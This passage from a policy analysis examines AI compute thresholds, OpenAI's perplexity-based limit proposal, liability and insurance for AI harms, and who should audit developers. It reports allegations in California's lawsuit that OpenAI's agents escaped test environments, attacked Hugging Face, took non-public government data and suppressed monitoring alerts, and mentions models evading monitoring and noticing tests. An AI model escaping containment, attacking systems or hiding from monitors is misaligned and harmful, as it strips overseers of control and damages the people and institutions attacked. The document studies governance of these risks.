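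A compute threshold could still work if every leading developer used the savings to train a larger and stronger model. McCandlish's disclosure shows that at least one advanced the frontier without doing so. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Such progress would also weaken international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might already be enough to train a dangerous model, or might be soon.

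Distillation can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller model whose training compute falls below the threshold. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but not released it. Anthropic had reportedly used it to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has disputed this, saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet.

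But a developer that can put most of a large model's ability into a small one has little commercial reason to sell the large one. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from its older large model and $15 for Sonnet, which outperformed it on several tests. The American laws would still cover a developer that sold only the small model if its large model was above the threshold, but they would not cover a different company that trained a small model on the large one's published answers.

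Reasoning models gain ability from compute that developers and customers use after training. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers at once, but might take only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in a model that works longer on each answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has found that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

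No compute threshold now in law counts the operations a model uses to answer queries. A customer could give the same model ten times as long to plan a cyberattack without changing the developer's training total. Counting these operations would be difficult because the total depends on what customers ask and keeps rising after release. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

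Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' capability scores with their pretraining loss, a measure of their text-prediction error before this later training. The table combines scores and losses from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The scores use Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

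| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | No estimate | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | No estimate | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Almost the same as 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Almost the same as 3.5 | 140 |

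The two Claude models are ten points apart even though Epoch's estimates of their compute are nearly equal. GPT-4.5 probably took nearly twice as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still scored lower. Epoch analyst Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model. These comparisons rest on rough estimates, but they suggest compute is a poor way to rank models of similar size.

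SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total, which removes one loophole, but it means a model can cross the American threshold while customers are already using it. For example, a developer might pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, release it, and add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning over the next six months. A developer cannot predict a model's total in advance if it keeps training the model indefinitely.

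### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch's list from mid-2025 contains 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Opus figure speculative and thinks the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25, half the threshold.

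Most of these numbers are educated guesses, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch labels nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch often estimates compute from a model's test scores, based on how much compute models with similar scores used. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25.

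*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, still put only "a handful" of models above 10^26, though it relied on Epoch's work from the year before. The number should grow quickly if training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

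The range around those figures is wide. Epoch's conservative scenario has about 10 such models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has about 80 and 528. The middle projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. If other developers resemble Anthropic, the number for 2027 may be closer to 10 than to 30. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model, but a law might require a report on each.

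*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The AI Office would then have to supervise far more models than anyone would call frontier models.

Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a fixed threshold burdens developers of ordinary models with audits and reports, and leaves out efficient models that may be dangerous. The burden is a smaller problem in the three American states, where the revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. If 235 models exceed the threshold in 2030, a few dozen companies or fewer may have made most of them. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct, because those states' definitions give officials no way to add one.

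Regulators face the same shortage of information as Epoch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that American and European rules had relied on developers' own compute figures, which regulators had no independent technical way to check. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. Chips that record their own operations would help, but leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use.

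### What could replace or supplement compute

Every other trigger has its own way of going wrong. The table includes perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

| Trigger | What it measures | How a developer could game it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of one model's training | Distil a larger model, or stop just below the line | Makers of efficient models and reasoning models |
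| Revenue | Commercial success | Delay sales, or sell through an unaffiliated partner | Well-funded start-ups with few customers |
| Research spending | A company's total effort | Let a partner pay, or label research as customer service | Small firms that adapt other companies' models |
| Capability tests | What a model does under test | Train it to fail, or test it carelessly | Models with dangers that no test covers |
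| Designation by a regulator | Officials' overall judgement | Withhold evidence, or lobby | Developers whom officials have not noticed |
| A moving compute threshold | Size relative to the largest models | Stay just below the line | Models with last year's dangerous abilities |
| Perplexity | Text prediction after pretraining | Choose convenient test data, or rely on later training | Models that gain most of their ability later |

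Research spending seems to identify the leading developers better than revenue does. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Heim and Koessler's estimates imply that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $35 million in mid-2026, so that spending would buy about 280 such runs. Much of the money goes on serving customers and running experiments, so the compute used to train any one model reveals little about the size of the company's effort.

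A spending test would have included Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained each model. It would also apply before the company had anything to sell. Lawmakers would need to exclude the cost of answering customers' queries, or the test would cover cloud companies that host models but do not develop them. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a cutoff of $1 billion a year would not have covered it that year.

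Capability tests are the most direct measure of danger. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. But tests come too late to decide who must secure a model's weights during training, so they work better as the second step that Heim and Koessler propose.

For small but dangerous models, the most useful supplement to the compute threshold is the European Commission's power to designate models below it. But a developer will not volunteer unflattering test results if it expects to have to prove its model harmless.

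Thresholds that move with the frontier would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch's middle projection has only 11 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030, compared with 235 above 10^26. But one company's very large run would raise the threshold for everyone else. A threshold of a tenth of the largest run would have been 4.6 × 10^25 after Grok 3. If xAI had then trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^26 and exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even though their abilities would have been the same.

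Experts disagree about whether compute thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower the 10^26 threshold used by the states to 10^25. A regulator with few staff could reasonably prefer the higher threshold because it would limit officials' workload. The lower one would cover efficient models, which could reasonably matter more to a legislature worried about a dangerous release.

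### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that the company tests each model on text it has kept out of training. At every point in the text, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

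log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

N is the number of tokens in the test. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 means about 2.1.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

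OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted to combine perplexity with other evaluations and to base the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had set no figure or date for the first limit.

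Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it does not change when a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the operations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Perplexity does not help with assessing reasoning or reinforcement learning, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz noticed from OpenAI's graph that the score had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the products had improved enormously. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3. A law that used perplexity alone would have treated those three years as almost no progress.

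In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, a more capable model, because GPT-4.5 predicted text better. Developers would also have a reason to game the measure. They could shift effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat to get a high score.

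Anthropic's data give some support to that last worry. On its automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest of four recent models scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. If larger pretrained models behave better, a limit on pretraining could reduce safety. Kaplan warned that larger models are also better at noticing tests, which may explain part of the improvement.

Comparing models from different companies would also be difficult. OpenAI's headline figures come from its internal code, which no competitor can use as test data. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so identical predictions can produce different scores. A regulator could write a standard test with a common unit, but a developer could stay below a legal threshold by training its model to predict that kind of text badly while keeping its coding skills.

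Kaplan would combine several measures: capability scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These measures are more informative than a single number but much less suitable for deciding which developers a law covers. An official can quickly compare a model's training compute with a 10^26 threshold, whereas Kaplan's measures require deep access to a company that is already under supervision.

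### Is a filter for the leading developers good enough?

Defenders of thresholds can answer most of these objections with Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter, which only has to catch the leading developers. Despite the criticism, Ansari also keeps training compute as a useful way to pick out models for closer examination.

Compute thresholds have identified companies fairly well. Most of the developers on Epoch's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations are familiar names, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The thresholds are less good at identifying which of a covered company's models matter. Lawmakers could fix this without choosing a new number by applying a covered developer's duties to all its most capable models, however much compute they used. SB 53 would then have required transparency reports for the frontier Claude models that used less than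 10^26 operations.

Open-weight models are a harder test of compute thresholds. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* named GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had previously estimated the gap in general ability at about four months. Epoch estimated that two older GLM models took 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. If GLM-5.3 took a similar amount, EU law would presume that it poses systemic risk, but SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model.

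Defenders can reply that the lag gives governments time. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest companies' models, officials who supervise those companies closely would learn of them months before anyone could download a similar model. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos, would arrive in October or November. By then, hospitals and banks could have fixed some of the weaknesses it would find.

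The best argument for keeping a compute filter is that it warns officials about leading models. That is also a reason to lower the American threshold, since officials get no warning about leading models that fall below it. The filter offers little protection against a small group that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it for attacks. The group's own training might cost a few thousand dollars, far below any compute or spending threshold, and the group would be unlikely to volunteer for a capability test.

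## Can lawsuits prevent harm on this scale?

If criminals used a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the model's developer whether or not the model had crossed a compute threshold. But it could sue only after the attack, and would first have to find out which model the attackers had used. Liability can prevent such an attack only if the developer expects to pay damages and so takes more care beforehand.

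Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the threat of lawsuits was strong enough. They wanted tort law to fill the gap until governments regulated AI properly, and to support those regulations afterwards. Weil replied with an essay on tort law as the centrepiece of AI governance. In 2026 Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, concluded that relying on liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse, because it can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. He had been more hopeful in September 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

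### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Suppose engineers suspect that a new model could help someone attack a power grid. If they test it and confirm the suspicion, the company has a record of what it knew. After an attack, the victims' lawyers could use that record to show that the model could cause the damage and that the company released it anyway. A jury might then award punitive damages as well as compensation. If the engineers never ran the test, the lawyers would have less evidence.

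A company can use a good testing record to show that it took care, so liability also gives it some reason to test. But Ramakrishnan thinks liability tends to strengthen the reluctance to test that bad publicity already creates. Makers of cars and chemicals are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators can order recalls or require tests. American law puts little comparable pressure on AI developers, although the public depends on them to discover most of the dangers.

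Weil's theory suggests strict liability as a remedy, because it rewards a company for finding a flaw before anyone gets hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues also listed it as a possible remedy, along with a legal duty to investigate risks.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be a partial solution at best. Juries would still punish a company more severely if it had known about the danger. Strict liability could also make it more tempting to hide the cause of an accident. A developer can log what customers do with a model if it sells access, but usually not if it publishes the weights. Publishing the weights may therefore be more dangerous for the public but safer for the company, because victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. A jury in a negligence case could at least decide that publishing the weights was careless, whereas under strict liability carelessness would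 not affect whether the developer had to pay compensation.

This argument is plausible, but Ramakrishnan supports it mainly with experience from toxic chemicals and other dangerous products, not with evidence from AI companies.

### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that a company cannot pay more than it has, and that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three levels of precaution for a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The table adds what each level would cost the developer under strict liability, assuming a disaster would take everything it owns.

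| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

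The comprehensive precautions would be best for society, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm, but the developer would be best off with the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. If a jury would clear a developer that took the advanced precautions, its total cost would be $50 million, and it would choose them over the basic ones. But his figures do not support his suggestion that negligence would also give it a significant reason to take the comprehensive precautions. They cost $200 million, while a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million. A court that applied Learned Hand's test exactly could make things worse, because it would find the advanced precautions inadequate and the developer would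 go back to the basic ones.

Weil's answer to this problem is compulsory insurance, which would help. Suppose the law required $10 billion of cover, roughly the maximum Weil reports for existing policies. A disaster would then cost the insurer and the developer $15 billion together. If the premium matched the risk, the advanced precautions would be the developer's cheapest choice, at $125 million in total. Comprehensive precautions would become the cheapest only if the two companies together stood to lose more than $37.5 billion.

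The prospect of bankruptcy might also make a developer more reckless after an accident. Suppose it learns that its model has caused $200 billion in damage, but the trial is years away. It could rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive. If that model also caused a disaster, the company would lose little, because it was probably going bankrupt anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". He thinks negligence law weakens the temptation, since more recklessness could turn the jury against the company. Weil's insurance requirement might prevent the gamble if insurers refused to cover the new model.

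### Proof, standards and delay

In an ordinary negligence case, victims must prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injury, not just that its model did. If a company skipped a month of testing, victims must show that the tests would have led it to fix or withhold the model. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argued in a later manuscript that this may be difficult because nobody can trace the cause through a model's inner workings. Weil regards this as another reason for strict liability, under which victims would only have to show that the model caused the injury.

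Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving victims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. The asbestos cases give AI victims some hope of compensation, but less hope that lawsuits will prevent harm, because the courts relaxed the rules after people had fallen ill.

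The two scholars also disagree about dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Weil says a court cannot call a developer careless if no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

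Courts will take time to decide what those precautions are. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, so they produce no ruling for other companies to follow. Judges and juries may also struggle with the technical evidence, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to the companies.

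Weil would avoid the delay by having legislatures set the liability rules in advance. He also thinks the technical problem is harder for regulators than for juries, because regulators have to estimate a model's dangers before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine how the model failed. Hindsight helps a jury judge one company, but it comes too late to help the people already injured.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also feared that liability would deter the wrong companies. If five developers estimate the risk of similar models and only one releases its model, that developer may be the one that most underestimated the danger. Weil would rely on insurers to correct its optimism, but this works only if insurers judge the risk better than the developer does, despite starting with less information.

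### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, is the first by a state over the attacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Mint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. One, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. The complaint says the company deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

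The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. As well as Hugging Face, the state cites Australian government websites, from which it alleges OpenAI's models obtained non-public data in June.

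These claims avoid some of the obstacles that injured people face. The state does not have to put a price on a catastrophe or trace one victim's loss to one missing test. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could prevent harm that the company could never pay for. In this respect, the suit resembles regulation more than a claim for damages.

However, the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would leave OpenAI to interpret the word, while writing a detailed order would take technical knowledge that few courts have. By the time the case ended, OpenAI might be testing very different models.

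The civil penalties look small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint names two parts of OpenAI. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If the court instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that the state says took part in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $3.5 million. But the suit also concerns misleading statements, and if the court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each one separately, the penalties would reach $5 billion. The number of violations matters far more than the penalty for each one. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but these would be hard to calculate for experiments on models the company had not sold.

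OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson also says, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company has created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

So far the case offers little evidence about whether lawsuits deter harm. Negligence and consumer protection law already applied to OpenAI in July, and they did not prevent the attack. But nobody knows how many other accidents the fear of lawsuits has prevented. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI said it was moving its tests to "more isolated" environments and investing in faster intervention. OpenAI made those promises before California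 sued, so the suit itself did not prompt them. Fear of a suit may have, but so may embarrassment or the prospect of new laws.

A ruling could provide better evidence that lawsuits can prevent harm if it identified a specific failure, such as letting a training run continue for two hours after an alert, and other developers then corrected the same failure. If OpenAI settled without admitting anything, its competitors would learn much less about what the law requires.

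The complaint gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. According to the Associated Press, it cites OpenAI's own reports that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also cites the company's long history of warning about AI cyberattacks as evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen one. Another developer's lawyers might advise it to publish less. But the state is also suing over reassuring statements that it considers false, and it accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the developer should make fewer promises about safety, which it could do without running fewer tests.

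### How suits over chatbots have fared

Families have brought a much larger group of cases over suicides and other harm that they blame on chatbots. In the best known, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, which showed that such a claim could survive an early challenge. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it, together with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, as Ramakrishnan records, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless.

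OpenAI faces many similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's competing model. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits in California, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Many of the product liability claims over ChatGPT are now in a single coordinated proceeding there, Tech Observer reports.

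Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product, of negligence and of unfair competition, so the plaintiff could still win if the court decided that ChatGPT was not a product. Some claims come from people who never used the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous.

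At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case about the cyberattacks. Florida brought ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Personal liability could give an executive a reason to be careful even if the company is close to bankruptcy, because he might lose his own money.

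Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. Lawsuits may have encouraged this, but so may bad publicity and new state laws. These cases suit the courts much better than a catastrophe would, because there is usually an identifiable victim, a saved conversation and damages that the company can afford. If the suits make chatbots safer for teenagers, that will be good evidence that liability works for harm of this size, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a developer from risking a million deaths.

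### Are insurers willing to cover AI?

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS worries that businesses will avoid AI if they cannot insure against its risks.

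Those exclusions concern corporate policies in general, so some insurers might still cover a frontier developer. But they are a bad sign for Weil's plan. If the law required insurance that nobody sold, it would in effect ban models from any developer that could not insure itself, even if no legislature had decided those models were too dangerous.

Some companies see an opportunity in AI insurance. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company describes a growing market that also includes Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. The writer stands to gain from that market's success, but admits that insurers' checks could become a formality.

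Insurers have improved cybersecurity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. In the 2010s they hesitated to cover cyberattacks because they could not assess the risk, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that holding developers responsible for all harm is the best way to make AI safe. AI insurers also face a harder task, because multi-factor authentication was a known precaution that an insurer could easily check, and nobody has an equivalent for stopping a capable model from deceiving its developer.

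Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the draft California Report, objects that insurance alone would not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. A developer has little reason to buy liability insurance if it expects to win every lawsuit.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money than ordinary insurance policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that regulators require developers to issue them. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money. Because that money would already be set aside, compensation would depend less on the developer staying solvent. Investors would still have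 to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and the bonds would cover only as much harm as they were willing to fund.

### What nuclear power and other industries suggest

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for compulsory insurance against a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act requires American reactor operators to carry insurance. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's policy covers, all operators must contribute to a shared pool, up to a legal limit. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants.

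Weil notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas and about as safe as wind and solar. Liability cannot explain much of this record, because Congress capped what operators could owe and federal regulators imposed strict safety rules. Weil says those rules have almost entirely stifled the building of new plants since the 1970s. The nuclear record therefore shows that compulsory insurance can work alongside licences and inspections, but not that it could replace them.

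Cars provide better evidence that lawsuits can expose danger. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers had directly helped start vehicle recalls by investigating defects. Those investigations protected drivers who had not yet had an accident. But a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

The history of vaccines shows that liability can deter companies from selling products that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan writes that fear of lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market. He cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that research flourished and new vaccines appeared after Congress protected manufacturers.

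### New liability laws in Europe and the United States

The EU has dropped one liability law for AI and kept another. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system to do harm. The Commission later withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press.

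The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, goes further in some ways. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects even if nobody proves they were careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. These rules answer much of the objection about causation.

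Lawsuits under the directive would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It covers only products that manufacturers have supplied or put into service, so it probably excludes an experimental model in a test. Even after release, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could protect developers from liability for the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil most.

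American lawmakers have mostly addressed narrower problems. One California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty, but it would not protect non-users whose computers a model attacked.

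Ramakrishnan suggests ways for legislatures to encourage companies to look for danger. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could have to pay personally if they neglected to hire such experts, or if the company skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used.

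These rules would make it more expensive for companies to remain ignorant of their risks, but mainly when victims sue and win. Directors could not pay for a $200 billion disaster either, though they might worry more about losing everything they own than about the company going bankrupt. Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that work before anyone gets hurt.

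## Who should check what developers say?

Ramakrishnan suggests two kinds of checker, officials and independent experts. Officials may lack the skill or access to find anything, and an expert whom the developer hires may lose a client by criticising it. Under California's SB 53, the developer does most of the checking itself.

### What each checker can see and do

A developer's own staff have the best access. They can run the model, read its training records and fix a fault the same day. But they answer to people who want to release the model, and they judge it against a framework the company wrote. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much its research had accelerated, which suggests that even an unusually open company needs outside review.

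Outside evaluators can think of tests that a developer's staff missed. Most are small nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The White House's September accord relies on such groups, but CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would fund them, what they could see or whom they would report to.

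Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal agencies and the National Laboratories to lead frontier model testing for this reason, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the rules for the current voluntary tests. They reviewed a draft of the secret testing framework and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

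| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Standard | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff, under SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Everything the company records | The company's own framework | A fine if the company breaks its framework |
| Invited evaluator, such as METR | Developer and evaluator agree | Varies | Whatever the developer allows | The evaluator's own methods | Publicity, subject to redactions |
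| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The statute and the company's framework | Publication, and a fine if the state proves a violation |
| CAISI | Government and developer agree | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer allows | Government tests | No power to require a change |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Taxpayers | Can demand documents and evaluate models | The AI Act | Fines, or withdrawal from the EU market |

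### Audit duties that lawmakers removed

California's legislature has tried several times to require outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a yearly audit. The following year, one version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor annually to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any materials it reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

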